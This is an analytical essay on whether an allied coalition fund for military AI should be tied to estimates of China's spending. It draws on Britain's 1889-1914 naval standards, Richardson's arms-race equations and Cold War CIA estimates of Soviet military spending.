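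By the Economist's calculation, America's treaty allies together spent more on defence than America did in 2025, after adjusting for purchasing power, so a general shortage of defence money can't fully explain the gap. But the allies divide that money among many national forces, and The Next Web points out that Europe has no AI companies comparable to the American ones.

The Next Web notes that Stanley's remarks also support the case for buying American products. Allies that learn from the Pentagon will probably end up using the same suppliers. In the worked example, Britain's share of a $400 million pool was $37 million. That is too little to create an alternative to those suppliers, but it could help adapt their products.

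### What the American figures do to a matching rule

A coalition fund equal to a quarter of the $1.6 billion estimate of Chinese purchases would be $400 million, or 0.7 percent of the $54.6 billion U.S. request. The fund would look larger beside other American figures.

| American figure | Amount | $400 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Drone group, 2027 request | $54.6 billion | 0.7% |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems, 2026 request | $13.4 billion | 3.0% |
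| Drone group, 2027 request, spread over five years | $10.9 billion a year | 3.7% |
| Software and controls for drones, 2027 request | $4.5 billion | 8.9% |
| Additional money for the drone group, Senate draft for 2027 | $3.0 billion | 13% |
| AI contracts, all agencies, money committed | $2.8 billion a year | 14% |

None of these comparisons is sound, because the Chinese figure doesn't cover the same things as the American one. It is an estimate of purchases in 2020 and leaves out research. The drone group's request is formally research money, a category officials say they chose because it lets them keep changing what they buy. The American figure also includes container platforms and interceptors that CSET's researchers would probably not have counted as AI in a Chinese contract. Both figures include vehicles, but vehicles make up about a third of the Chinese contracts and most of the American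 request for 2026.

The Pentagon isn't consistent about its own categories either. The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026), a set of slides, lists $20.6 billion for "other autonomous and remotely operated systems" on top of Drone Dominance. The longer budget document gives the same $20.6 billion as the total for counter-drone systems, $14.4 billion of which is already part of Drone Dominance. A coalition would therefore count different spending depending on which document it used.

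Contract counts for the two countries use more similar methods, since researchers searched public records for AI in both cases. The Chinese awards with listed prices in CSET's later study total about $270 million a year, while the American figure is about ten times that, at $2.8 billion a year. The real gap is probably smaller, because the Chinese notices leave out so much.

Even so, the United States very likely spends more than a quarter of what China does, even without a fund. Its $2.8 billion a year exceeds both the $400 million and the $2.4 billion that the high case for 2026 would require. A rule that counted members' national budgets would therefore set the fund at zero. If the rule ignored those budgets, the coalition would need another reason to want the extra $400 million, such as giving smaller members access to systems they can't afford alone. Under the earlier cost-sharing, the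 United States would pay $286 million of it, and the other four members would contribute $114 million of new money.

### The spending-gap argument and private investment

In 2019, Schumer warned that China was outspending America several times over and would pull ahead if America didn't invest. It is now hard to argue that America isn't investing in military AI. The Pentagon has asked for more in one year than Schumer wanted to spend in five, and the available figures don't show China ahead. But his ratios appear to have concerned government AI spending in general, so military budgets alone aren't enough to refute them.

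Government totals are misleading when companies invest much more than governments do. Denford and colleagues cite a projection of $2.52 trillion in worldwide AI spending for 2026. The Pentagon's $102.5 billion mandatory request for AI and drones is about 4 percent of that, even if all of it is counted in a single year. Companies also pay to develop the models that armed forces use. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform gives its staff access to American commercial models at a small fraction of what they cost to build.

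Counting private investment would probably make America's position look stronger. Denford and colleagues quote an estimate that the United States has 4,011 data centres, nearly eight times as many as any other country, although the number of data centres is a poor guide to their computing power.

But a government can't always use what its companies build. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its tools for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The defence secretary then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which effectively ended its work for the federal government. Private spending can also help a rival, as when the PLA uses DeepSeek's free models. Schumer's critics are right that government totals leave out most of the investment, but adding private money wouldn't give a coalition a reliable number to match, since nobody knows how much of it serves either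 military.

### Whether money is the constraint

An army can spend heavily on AI without getting much it can use. The Pentagon's record gives some support to the view that slow adoption is the real limit. In 2023 it announced Replicator, a programme to field large numbers of cheap drones to counter China. By 2025 the programme was struggling, and late that year the Pentagon folded it into the new drone group, according to an opinion article in Defense One (2026).

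Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the money it received under the law, a delay the Senate Appropriations Committee criticises in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee also says the Pentagon is too slow to buy new technology and to use battlefield lessons in training. Denford and colleagues still describe federal AI as experimental, and 87 percent of the firms in their data have only one or two contracts.

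People often cite Ukraine as evidence that scale is not decisive. The Next Web notes that Ukraine has significantly affected the battlefield with cheap autonomous systems that it improves every few weeks, using a fraction of the Five Eyes countries' resources. It is less clear that this approach could make up for a large disadvantage in computing power.

Pentagon officials answer that the drone group is meant to speed up adoption. Jules Hurst, the department's acting comptroller, told reporters that the group tests systems alongside the companies that make them and gives immediate feedback, while the armed services run many of the programmes. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney said drones now change within weeks, so the Pentagon shouldn't commit to one design for years. Part of the request would also support adoption by paying to train operators and planners. These are plans, though, and DefenseScoop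 reported that officials were reluctant to discuss what the group had achieved.

The Senate committee gives a different answer, which seems more convincing. It blames part of the delay on irregular funding, because companies won't expand production unless they expect orders to continue. It wants steady annual increases and writes that "none will be achieved by one-time infusions of cash alone". Replicator's history fits this explanation, since the programme lacked both consistent funding and a permanent home in the Pentagon. On this view, money matters, but a predictable budget can do more than a larger one-time sum.

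A matching rule would change the coalition's budget whenever analysts changed their estimate of the rival's spending. The high estimate of China's military AI spending in 2026 is more than four times the low one, and a fund that moved between the two could not promise suppliers steady orders. The coalition could fix its budget for several years, but it would then be matching an out-of-date estimate.

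## Britain's naval standards and the colonies' contributions, 1889 to 1914

Britain faced the same choice between steady orders and an up-to-date estimate in 1889, when its government promised a navy as strong as the next two navies combined. Parliament put a programme of 70 warships into law and paid for it over about five years. The promise remained in place after the programme ended, and until 1914 British ministers publicly counted rival fleets and built in proportion to them. From 1909, several colonies offered ships or money. This is probably the closest historical precedent for a matching fund, although Britain paid most of the cost.

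### The two-power standard

Lord George Hamilton, First Lord of the Admiralty and the minister responsible for the navy, explained the standard to the House of Commons in March 1889. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, he said the fleet should "at least be equal to the naval strength of any two other countries". He had found the rule in his predecessors' speeches. But Europe had once had only one other considerable navy, and now four or five states were spending heavily, so the same rule required a larger fleet. As a matching rule, the standard had a rate of 100 percent of two rivals' combined fleets.

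The programme consisted of ten battleships, 42 cruisers and 18 torpedo gunboats, at an estimated cost of £21.5 million including guns. Private shipyards would build 32 of the ships with £10 million from a special fund, and the navy's own dockyards would build the other 38 out of the ordinary budget. The deadline was April 1894. Hamilton also wanted the navy to keep any shipbuilding money left over at the end of each year, because returning it to the Treasury meant taxing people twice for the same ship.

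He expected the ordinary budget for building the ships to fall as they neared completion, from £2.6 million in 1891–92 to £740,000 in 1893–94. A supporter quoted in Hansard's *Naval Defence Bill (No. 186)* thought the programme would show foreign countries "how impossible it is to compete with us". An opponent, also quoted in Hansard, wondered whether France would build more ships in response, and where the policy would end if it did. He added that estimates based on other countries' fleets were always wrong.

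The opponent was more accurate about the budget. In December 1893, four months before the deadline, Hamilton, by then out of office, asked the Commons to demand that "a considerable addition should at once be made to the Navy" (Hansard).

### The forecast of 1909

A large warship took two to three years to build, so the Admiralty had to forecast its rivals' fleets as well as count them. By 1909 it was counting dreadnoughts, a type of big-gun battleship Britain had introduced in 1906, and the fast battlecruisers built on similar lines. Germany built its ships to a timetable set by published Fleet Laws. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* explains that, based on this timetable, Britain expected Germany to have no more than 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912.

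In late 1908 reports reached London that Germany had secretly ordered ships ahead of schedule and was already collecting materials for them. The Admiralty now thought that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts, or even 21, against Britain's 18. Arthur Balfour, the opposition leader, told Parliament that Germany would have 21 by July 1912 if it kept up this pace and might have 25, according to The Spectator (1909).

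| Figure | German dreadnoughts |
|---|---|
| Published timetable, spring 1912 | 13 |
| Admiralty's fear, spring 1912 | 17 |
| Admiralty's worst case, spring 1912 | 21 |
| Balfour's highest figure, July 1912 | 25 |
| In service at the end of March 1912 | 9 |
| In service at the end of 1912 | 13 |

The last two rows count ships by the date they entered service. The German government said at the time that it would have no more than 13 in 1912, and it kept to that limit.

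Much of the Admiralty's evidence concerned Germany's capacity to build ships rather than actual construction. Philip Dumas, the British naval attaché in Berlin, toured the shipyards in 1906 and estimated that at full capacity they could produce nine battleships and three battlecruisers in 33 months. Heavy guns and their turrets took longer to make than hulls, so the Admiralty also watched the arms maker Krupp, which was rapidly enlarging its works at Essen. One informant on Krupp, H. H. Mulliner, managed a British gun factory that would profit from a naval scare. The Admiralty knew this and wanted confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". The Economist argued in 1912, in an article preserved by the newspaper archive Papers Past, that the arms trade depended on regular panics.

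Seligmann (2010) finds that much of the intelligence was accurate and that the Admiralty sincerely believed it. Reginald McKenna, then First Lord, told Parliament in July 1909 that Germany had laid down one ship early. The mistake was to assume that early orders and spare capacity would lead to early completion. McKenna had admitted in March 1909 that "we do not know, as we thought we did, the rate" of German construction, a remark that an MP later read back to him (Hansard 1910).

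Britain still based its shipbuilding on the forecast. The government had planned four large ships for 1909 and asked for power to order four more if Germany's building required it. The press and the opposition demanded all eight. In July McKenna confirmed the extra four, for completion by March 1912. By then he had further reasons, recorded in Hansard's *Shipbuilding Naval Policy*. Italy and Austria-Hungary had each announced four ships, and over the previous three years Britain had laid down eight large armoured ships to Germany's eleven.

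In 1911 an MP asked why Britain would complete 20 dreadnoughts in 1912 instead of 16, if the extra four had depended on Germany having 17. According to Hansard (1911), McKenna replied that the answer was too long for question time. The four ships cost roughly £8 million to £9 million, at the price a later First Lord put on German ships. They weren't wasted, because they raised Britain's margin over the 13 ships Germany had at the end of 1912 from 23 percent to 54 percent, close to the margin Britain soon adopted as policy.

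Forecasts of German spending were much more accurate than forecasts of German ships. A speaker in Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1908-9* expected the German naval budget to reach £23 million in 1911. The Admiralty gave a figure of £22.0 million for 1911–12, according to Hansard (1912), or £21.5 million after removing items such as lighthouses that the British navy didn't pay for. Germany published its naval budget and building law. China publishes neither for military AI, so estimates of its effort have to rely more on the sort of inference that failed in 1909.

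### A 60 percent margin over Germany

Winston Churchill had opposed the eight ships in cabinet, but by March 1912 he was First Lord and had to explain the navy's standard. In Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1912-13* he says that the two-power standard had made sense when the next two navies belonged to France and Russia, also Britain's most likely enemies. One strong navy under a single government, close to British shores, was a different danger. The old rule now required too few ships if it counted only European navies, he says, and people had stretched it to include the United States to justify the ships Britain needed.

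The new standard was 60 percent more dreadnoughts than Germany, or a matching rate of 160 percent. Churchill announced in advance what Britain would do if Germany built more:

| German ships over six years | British ships over six years | British ships for each German ship |
|---|---|---|
| 12, under the existing law | 21 | 1.75 |
| 14 | 25 | 1.79 |
| 15 | 27 | 1.80 |

The actual ratios are above 1.6 partly because Britain couldn't build fractions of a ship. Churchill also set a higher rate of two British ships for every extra German one. He expected the basic 60 percent margin to rise over time, since it was enough only while Britain had a large lead in older battleships.

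The rule also applied to reductions. If Germany skipped the three ships it was due to start in 1913, Britain would cancel five, and Germany would save £6 million to £7 million. Churchill called this a "holiday" and pointed out that it needed no treaty, but Germany didn't take up the offer.

He doubted that a percentage was the right measure for war. He argued that the difference in numbers is what counts in battle, because if the fleets lose ship for ship, the larger one is left with that difference. A fleet of 16 facing 10 would have 6 ships left, and a fleet of 32 facing 20 would have 12, although the margin is 60 percent in both cases. A fixed percentage therefore gives the stronger side a growing surplus as both fleets expand.

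Britain's margin also depended on the starting date of the count. An MP calculated in June 1912 that Britain had provided for 30 armoured ships since 1906 and Germany for 24, a margin of only 25 percent. Churchill objected that the count was incomplete (Hansard, 1912). In February 1913 he told the Commons that Britain would have its 60 percent margin in completed dreadnoughts by the end of March (Hansard, 1913).

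### What the colonies paid for

Britain set its naval standard without the colonies, which had no agreed shares of the cost. Each colonial government made its own offer and wanted something different in return. Hamilton's 1889 plan already included money from Australia, but the larger offers followed the naval scare of 1909, when Britain asked the self-governing dominions to help pay for ships.

New Zealand gave the Royal Navy a battlecruiser, HMS *New Zealand*, hoping that Britain would in return keep modern warships in the Pacific, where Japan's fleet was growing. Britain kept the ship in European waters. The International Churchill Society (2015) says New Zealand later refused to contribute when Churchill was adding up what the dominions would provide.

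In 1912 the Federated Malay States offered Britain a battleship, HMS *Malaya*, and they paid for it. They appear to have asked for nothing specific in return beyond British protection. But British officials largely ran their governments, so the gift is poor evidence of what an independent state would pay.

Australia decided to have its own fleet, led by the battlecruiser HMAS *Australia*. It wanted ships in its own waters and under its own government in peacetime. Its spending added to the empire's strength, but Britain couldn't count on sending those ships to the North Sea.

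Wilfrid Laurier's Liberal government founded a Canadian navy in 1910, starting with two former British ships. His Conservative successor, Robert Borden, introduced a bill in December 1912 to give Britain $35 million for three of the largest warships, and wanted a Canadian voice in British foreign policy in return. The Canadian House of Commons passed the bill on 15 May 1913, but the Senate, where the Liberals had a majority, rejected it two weeks later. The Senate's vote removed three ships from Churchill's plans, equal to more than half of the five he had expected Britain to need in 1913.

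Even a contribution that arrived might not have enlarged the navy. In July 1909 the opposition MP Arthur Lee asked whether the government would use the colonial offers to add to its eight ships or to replace some of them and save money. If a rule fixes the total number of ships, a gift can reduce the main payer's bill without changing the fleet. A coalition would also have to state whether contributions count towards the matched amount or come on top of it.

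Of these contributions, only the New Zealand and Malay ships resembled a pooled fund, because the Royal Navy controlled them. Canada and Australia, which had far more people than New Zealand, preferred their own navies or wanted a say in policy.

### Richardson's arms race model

The opponent who asked in 1889 where the policy would end was asking a mathematical question, and Lewis Fry Richardson later tried to answer it. Richardson was an English physicist and a Quaker who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War. He described two hostile states with a pair of equations:

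dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

- x and y are the two states' levels of arms, usually measured by military spending, and t is time. The left-hand sides are the speeds at which those levels change.
- k is how strongly the first state reacts to the second's arms, and l is how strongly the second reacts to the first's.
- a and b are "fatigue", the pressure to cut back because arms are expensive.
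- g and h are grievances, which make each state arm whatever the other does. They are negative if a state is content.

Spending stops changing when both left-hand sides are zero. For the first state, this gives x = (k/a)y + g/a, so in the long run it adds k/a dollars for each dollar its rival adds. The rival in turn adds l/b dollars for each dollar the first state adds. One extra dollar from the rival therefore eventually leads it to add another (k/a) × (l/b) dollars.

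If that product is less than 1, or equivalently if ab is greater than kl, each round of replies is smaller than the last and spending settles. If kl is greater than ab, each round is larger than the last and spending grows without limit. Spending can instead fall towards disarmament if both sides start low enough or are content enough.

Smith's *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020) gives Britain's two-power standard as a real example of such a reaction. A matching rule is another, because it makes part of k public. Suppose a and b are both 1, so that k is the coalition's matching rate, and the coalition has no other reason to spend. Its rival wants to spend $3 billion for its own reasons and adds a dollar for every dollar in the coalition's fund. The table shows what each side spends, in billions of dollars, as they respond to each other in turn, at a matching rate of 25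 percent and at Churchill's 160 percent.

| Round | Rival, 25% rate | Fund, 25% rate | Rival, 160% rate | Fund, 160% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 0.94 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 3.94 | 0.98 | 15.5 | 24.8 |
| 4 | 3.98 | 1.00 | 27.8 | 44.4 |
| Long run | 4.00 | 1.00 | no limit | no limit |

At 25 percent, ab is 1 and kl is 0.25, and spending settles, though the fund still leads the rival to spend $1 billion more than it wanted to. At 160 percent, kl is 1.6, and spending in the model keeps rising without limit.

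A low matching rate isn't always safe, because k includes everything else the members do in response to the rival. If their national budgets already rise by 80 cents for each dollar the rival adds, a fund that matches 25 percent of the rival's increase raises k from 0.80 to 1.05 and makes a stable rivalry unstable.

The rival's reaction matters just as much. At a rate of 160 percent, the Anglo-German race would have settled as long as Germany added fewer than 0.63 ships for each extra British one. Germany may well have reacted less than that, since the Fleet Laws set its programme years ahead. Between 1906 and 1909 Britain cut its building and Germany increased its own, the opposite of what matching predicts. The Admiralty used this argument in a 1912 memorandum for Canada, reposted in the forum thread *I have found the Most Perfectly British Thing Ever*, to deny that British building had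 forced Germany to expand. The Admiralty had an obvious interest in saying so, but the ship numbers support its claim for those three years.

Richardson also considered states that react to the gap between the two sides' spending instead of the rival's total. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* show that if both states do so, spending always settles. He thought this model was incomplete because arms races do happen, but it suggests a safer rule for a fund. If a coalition paid for a share of the gap, the rule would never lead it to spend more than its rival.

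### The fit to the budgets of 1909 to 1913

Richardson tested the model on the defence budgets of the two European alliances, in millions of pounds.

| Year | France and Russia | Germany and Austria-Hungary | Total | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 115.3 | 83.9 | 199.2 | |
| 1910 | 119.4 | 85.4 | 204.8 | 5.6 |
| 1911 | 127.8 | 87.1 | 214.9 | 10.1 |
| 1912 | 145.0 | 93.7 | 238.7 | 23.8 |
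| 1913 | 166.7 | 122.3 | 289.0 | 50.3 |

He assumed that the alliances were alike, with k equal to l and a equal to b. If the two equations are then added, the yearly increase plotted against total spending should form a straight line with a slope of k − a. The four points lie very close to a line with a slope of about 0.73 a year, so k is greater than a and the race is unstable.

The line reaches zero at about £194 million, which in the model is the amount of arms spending that trade and other goodwill between the alliances could have offset. Richardson (1938), in *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, had redefined x as "threats minus co-operation" to allow for this. Spending was £5 million above that level in 1909, and the excess roughly doubled every year, to £95 million in 1913. Richardson wrote that he was "incredulous" at how well the data fitted (quoted in Futility Closet, *The Tipping Point*,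 2016).

He was right to be suspicious, because four points are very few for a line with two adjustable numbers, and more than half of the last increase came from Germany in a single year. Adding the two alliances' spending together also hides who was reacting to whom. French and Russian spending rose by 26 percent between 1909 and 1912, while German and Austrian spending rose by 12 percent, and Germany and Austria caught up only in 1913. Britain isn't in the data, so the fit doesn't test its naval standards.

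Smith raises the deeper problem that spending would also grow exponentially if each country's arms industry and generals pushed it up for domestic reasons, or if both sides feared a third. He reports that most surveys find little evidence of stable equations of this kind in later spending data. India and Pakistan seemed to follow one from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both became nuclear powers. The results can also change with the exchange rate used to compare budgets, which already makes China's budget hard to estimate. Richardson himself said that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

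### Whether Britain won the race

Britain's standards are a fair test of the parity argument, which holds that a state must not let a rival outspend it for long. The evidence on ships supports the argument. By 1914 the German navy was the second largest in the world and about 40 percent smaller than Britain's, close to what a 60 percent British margin implies. According to The Spectator, Churchill said in March 1913 that the two governments agreed in practice on the proportions of their fleets without having made a bargain. Those who credit British persistence say Germany gave up because it saw that Britain would always outbuild it.

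Another explanation for Germany's retreat is that its army needed the money. Germany's total defence budget rose by 40 percent in 1913, and armies accounted for most of the growth in defence spending across the continent. Germany feared France and Russia on land, and would have had less money for battleships even if Britain had built fewer. The two explanations fit together, since spending on a naval race that Germany couldn't win was the obvious thing to cut to pay for the army.

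Britain also had advantages that a matching rule can't supply. Seligmann describes how its shipyards had long been able to start ships later than a rival's and finish them sooner. The 1909 scare was alarming because Germany seemed to have caught up. Winning didn't make the navy cheaper, either. The navy estimates reached £40.6 million in 1910, according to Hansard (1910), and those of 1914 were the largest ever presented, according to The Spectator (1914).

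The less favourable reading is that Britain kept its lead but still ended up at war. 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) concludes that the race both resulted from the hostility between the two countries and shaped it. The same encyclopedia's article on the wider arms race, *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* (2014), goes further and says that British fear of the German fleet "contributed heavily" to the war. The race pushed Britain towards France and caused diplomacy to fail in February 1912, when the British minister Richard Haldane sought naval cuts in Berlin and the Germans asked for a promise of British neutrality that he couldn't give.

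The matching rule probably deserves little of the blame for this. The naval race was slowing before 1914, and the war began with a crisis between land powers. The German fleet was designed to threaten Britain, so Britain would have had reason to fear it under any budget rule. The rule failed most clearly in 1909, when a bad estimate of an ordinary German programme caused a public panic.

### Studies of whether arms races lead to war

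One case can't show whether arms races usually make war more likely, so researchers have looked at many cases. Richardson looked through historians' accounts of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929 and found that they mentioned arms races for only ten. Because he counted only wars, his count leaves out arms races that ended peacefully.

In a 1979 study, Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between states to see which had followed a rapid arms build-up on both sides. Of the 28 that had, 23 ended in war, compared with three of the other 71. Critics objected to how he measured arms races and chose disputes. He also split the world wars into pairs of opposing states, so one large war could count many times.

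Paul Diehl repeated the test in 1983 with a different measure and 86 disputes. War followed three of the 13 disputes with an arms race (23 percent) and nine of the 73 without one (12 percent). With so few cases, that difference could easily be chance.

Susan Sample tried to settle the matter in 1997 by testing combinations of the rival measures and sets of disputes. Her article, *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, finds a positive and statistically significant link between arms races and escalation in every combination. Removing the disputed pairs from the world wars makes little difference. Later work suggests that nuclear weapons may weaken the link.

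All three studies start with disputes, so they miss any arms race that prevented one. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison avoided this problem in a 2005 study by identifying arms races among rival states between 1816 and 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. Arms races were associated with a higher chance of both disputes and war, which counts against the idea that they usually deter conflict.

Researchers still disagree about whether arms races cause wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, ask whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious, and want researchers to follow the same rivals over longer periods. The link could be spurious because states that expect to fight each other have a reason to arm, so they would probably arm and fight more often than other states even if the weapons had no effect on the chance of war.

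## American estimates of Soviet military spending and the effort to outspend Moscow

Germany published its naval budget before the First World War, so Britain knew roughly what its rival was spending. Moscow, by contrast, released one defence figure a year, which hardly any Western analyst believed. For 1985 it announced 19.1 billion rubles. American analysts estimated that it had actually spent more than 78 billion in 1984, measured in 1970 prices, according to CIA's *Rubles* (1985), a set of secret papers that the Central Intelligence Agency sent to the White House.

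The CIA's own estimates of Soviet military spending influenced American budgets, although no formula linked the two. In 1976 the Pentagon pushed for a record budget partly by citing a CIA assessment that the Soviets were outspending America by as much as 60 percent. Two years later the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Congress that the Soviet military effort largely explained the size of the American one, along with uncertainty abroad. Both examples come from *CIA Estimates of Soviet Military Expenditure* (Becker, 1980), testimony to Congress by an analyst at RAND, a research institute that works for the Pentagon.

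### How the CIA priced the Soviet forces

The CIA used a "building-block" method to estimate Soviet military spending. Analysts counted Soviet troops, weapons and bases, estimated what each would cost at American prices, and added up the results. For 1983, the total was $235 billion, compared with $204 billion for the United States.

Dollars show how large the Soviet effort was beside the American one, but not how heavily it weighed on the Soviet economy. For that the agency needed rubles. It had enough Soviet data to price personnel, construction and research directly, as CIA's *Dollar Cost Analysis of Soviet Defense Activities* (1981) explains. For most weapons it had no Soviet price, so analysts estimated a dollar cost and converted it with a set of ruble-dollar ratios. (CSET's contract method for the PLA avoids this step, because it takes a share of a budget in yuan.)

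Using American prices inflates estimates of military spending for a country with many poorly paid conscripts. Suppose that a soldier costs $20,000 a year in the United States and 2,000 rubles in the Soviet Union, and that an aircraft costs $20 million in the United States and 10 million rubles in the Soviet Union. These prices and the forces in the table are invented.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
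|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 2 million | 4 million |
| Aircraft bought in the year | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Total at American prices | $80 billion | $100 billion |
| Total at Soviet prices | 24 billion rubles | 18 billion rubles |

The Soviet Union spent 25 percent more on its military than the United States when both were measured at American prices, but 25 percent less at Soviet prices. Economists call this the index number problem. Each country buys more of what is cheap at home, so its spending looks larger when measured at the other country's prices.

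The CIA acknowledged the problem, and its rough calculations in rubles showed a smaller Soviet lead. It rarely did detailed ruble calculations, partly because Soviet industry could not have made some American equipment at any sensible price, and there was little demand for them. Becker quotes the head of Air Force intelligence, who called such a comparison "rather meaningless to us, since we don't spend rubles".

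Dollar pricing also raises the estimate of Soviet spending when American soldiers get a pay rise. Defense and the National Interest, a commentary site, makes this complaint about a chart that Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, used in January 1982 to justify a large increase in military spending. In the example, a 10 percent pay rise would add $4 billion to the American total and $8 billion to the Soviet total, although nothing in the Soviet Union had changed. A fund with a matching rate of 25 percent would then grow by $2 billion.

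Only weeks earlier, in a memo preparing the CIA's director to discuss the dollar figures with Weinberger, the agency's head of Soviet analysis had conceded that people sometimes misused the comparison and that it might cause as much confusion as insight. The analyst also defended the figures as the only way to compare the two militaries mission by mission.

### The doubling of 1976

In the spring of 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimates of Soviet military spending in rubles and of the share of Soviet output that went to defence. It had previously put that share at 6 to 8 percent, though a 1975 Department of Defense paper had suggested that 10 to 20 percent was more likely. After the revision, the CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* put the share at 11 to 13 percent for 1967 to 1977, depending on what counted as defence.

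The agency said Soviet forces were no larger than it had thought. It had been using the wrong ruble-dollar ratios, and the same weapons cost the Soviet economy about twice as many rubles as the agency had estimated. A fund that matched the ruble estimate would have had to double its budget, but one that matched the dollar estimate would not, because that estimate used American prices.

Many critics doubted that prices alone could explain the new estimate. William Colby, a former CIA director, had told Congress that equipment and construction took about 20 percent of Soviet defence spending in 1972. The new estimate put them at about 40 percent of a total twice as large, a fourfold increase. Other critics suspected that the CIA had given in to the Pentagon.

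Even people who accepted the new number drew opposite conclusions from it. Hawks saw proof that Moscow was determined to gain military superiority. Les Aspin, a Democratic congressman, thought it meant the Soviets could not expand much further "without pushing their people to the wall". If the same forces cost twice as much as previously thought, Aspin's reading seems better, since the Soviets were bearing a heavier burden without being any stronger.

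Alice Rivlin, who directed the Congressional Budget Office, wrote that the United States should decide its spending by asking what would serve its objectives, not how the total would compare with the Soviet one. Becker partly disagreed, arguing that people will always compare budgets because money is the most general way to add up missiles, aircraft and troops. But he accepted that one year's spending doesn't measure military power, which comes from equipment bought over many years, and preferred totals for a decade. A fund that matched a rival's annual budget would also rely on a figure that doesn't measure military power.

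### Team B and the slowdown that analysts missed

The CIA announced the doubling before Team B, a panel of outside critics, first met in August 1976 (*First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives*), though it is easily mistaken for the panel's work. The agency's director, George H. W. Bush, had approved three outside panels, including Team B. The other two dealt with missile accuracy and air defences, according to Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*.

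Team B wrote in 1976 that its task was to see whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than official estimates allowed, which meant it was asked to argue only one side. The Senate Intelligence Committee later criticised the exercise because the panel represented only one segment of opinion and spent much of its effort attacking old estimates. The secret results had also leaked to the press in garbled form. The committee still thought the official estimates needed to improve.

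Team B mostly disputed estimates of Soviet intentions, but according to the encyclopedia article *Team B*, it also argued that the Soviet Union did not face the financial constraints that Western governments did. Later estimates count against this claim, since they indicate that Soviet weapons purchases had probably stopped growing by the time the panel met.

In 1983, the CIA told Congress that Soviet military spending had risen by about 2 percent a year from 1978 to 1981, down from 4 to 5 percent in the previous decade, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *CIA, Pentagon disagree on Soviet arms spending* (1983). Weapons purchases had barely grown since the mid-1970s, and the agency estimated their growth at less than 1 percent a year in its 1985 papers.

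The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) saw no slowdown and estimated growth of 6 to 7 percent. But Mather reported the following year, in *N.A.T.O. finds Soviet defence budget low*, that a confidential NATO study supported the CIA's conclusion. The two American agencies eventually agreed that a slowdown had begun in 1974, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*.

Nobody was sure of the cause. The CIA suggested trouble with new weapons, transport bottlenecks and a decision to modernise industry first. Robert Gates, its deputy director, thought Soviet leaders might have considered their existing rate of purchases high enough.

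Between 1976 and 1983, when its arms purchases were supposedly stagnant, the Soviet Union bought 1,100 intercontinental missiles, 5,000 fighter aircraft and more than 15,000 tanks. A country could reasonably worry about purchases this large whether or not they were growing.

The delay is a serious problem for a matching rule, though. If allies had set a budget in 1976 and raised it by 4.5 percent a year to keep pace, while Soviet spending rose by 2 percent a year, their budget would have been 18 percent too high by 1983.

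Historians still disagree about how well the CIA estimated Soviet military spending. *Rubles, Dollars, and Power* (2018) compares a critical account by Andrew Marshall and Abram Shulsky, who took part in the original debate, with a more favourable one by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, and finds that the two mostly complement each other. The Heritage Foundation (2024), a conservative think tank, wants the US government to reopen the offices that made these estimates and have them do the same for China. AI would be harder to count than tanks or missile silos, because satellite photographs can't show which software a drone is running.

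### Choosing weapons that are expensive to answer

Some strategists wanted to do more than keep up with Moscow. Under a policy of cost imposition, a state picks programmes that its rival will feel bound to answer and that hurt the rival more than the state itself. Brookings' *Winning The Peace Through Cost Imposition* calls the result a "hardship differential".

The standard example is the bomber. The Soviet Union had a very long border, and bombers could approach from many directions and at low altitude, so defending against them required radars, missiles and interceptors across the whole country. In 2012 Andrew Krepinevich and two colleagues at CSBA, a defence think tank in Washington, argued that the American B-1 bomber had made Moscow invest in air defence "at the expense of offensive capabilities".

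The CIA's 1985 papers confirm that the Soviets were spending on such defences, including new interceptors, a network of new radars and the SA-10 missile, which was better than older models against low-flying aircraft. But the B-1 entered service only in 1986, and the Soviet Union had been building air defences against earlier American bombers for decades. The evidence therefore supports a claim about American bombers in general better than one about the B-1. It also can't show that Moscow would otherwise have spent the money on offensive weapons.

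The cost-imposition argument gives little support to a matching rule, because it concerns which weapons to buy and the rule sets only how much to spend. The rule also leaves the coalition reacting to its rival, since it has to spend more whenever the rival does.

### Whether the build-up bankrupted the Soviet Union

Reagan believed that money was America's greatest advantage over the Soviet Union. *Trump Is Blundering Into a New Arms Race With Russia* (The Moscow Times, 2024) quotes his memoir: "We could outspend them forever." American military spending rose by about 53 percent after inflation between 1980 and 1986. According to the popular claim, Moscow went bankrupt trying to keep up.

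Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein wrote in The Atlantic in 1994 that Soviet military spending had stayed roughly constant throughout the 1980s. The blog post *Let's end this nonsense* (2012) reproduces the passage. They found that neither the American build-up under Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan nor the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, had any real effect on the Soviet total. They thought SDI had, at most, shifted some money within it.

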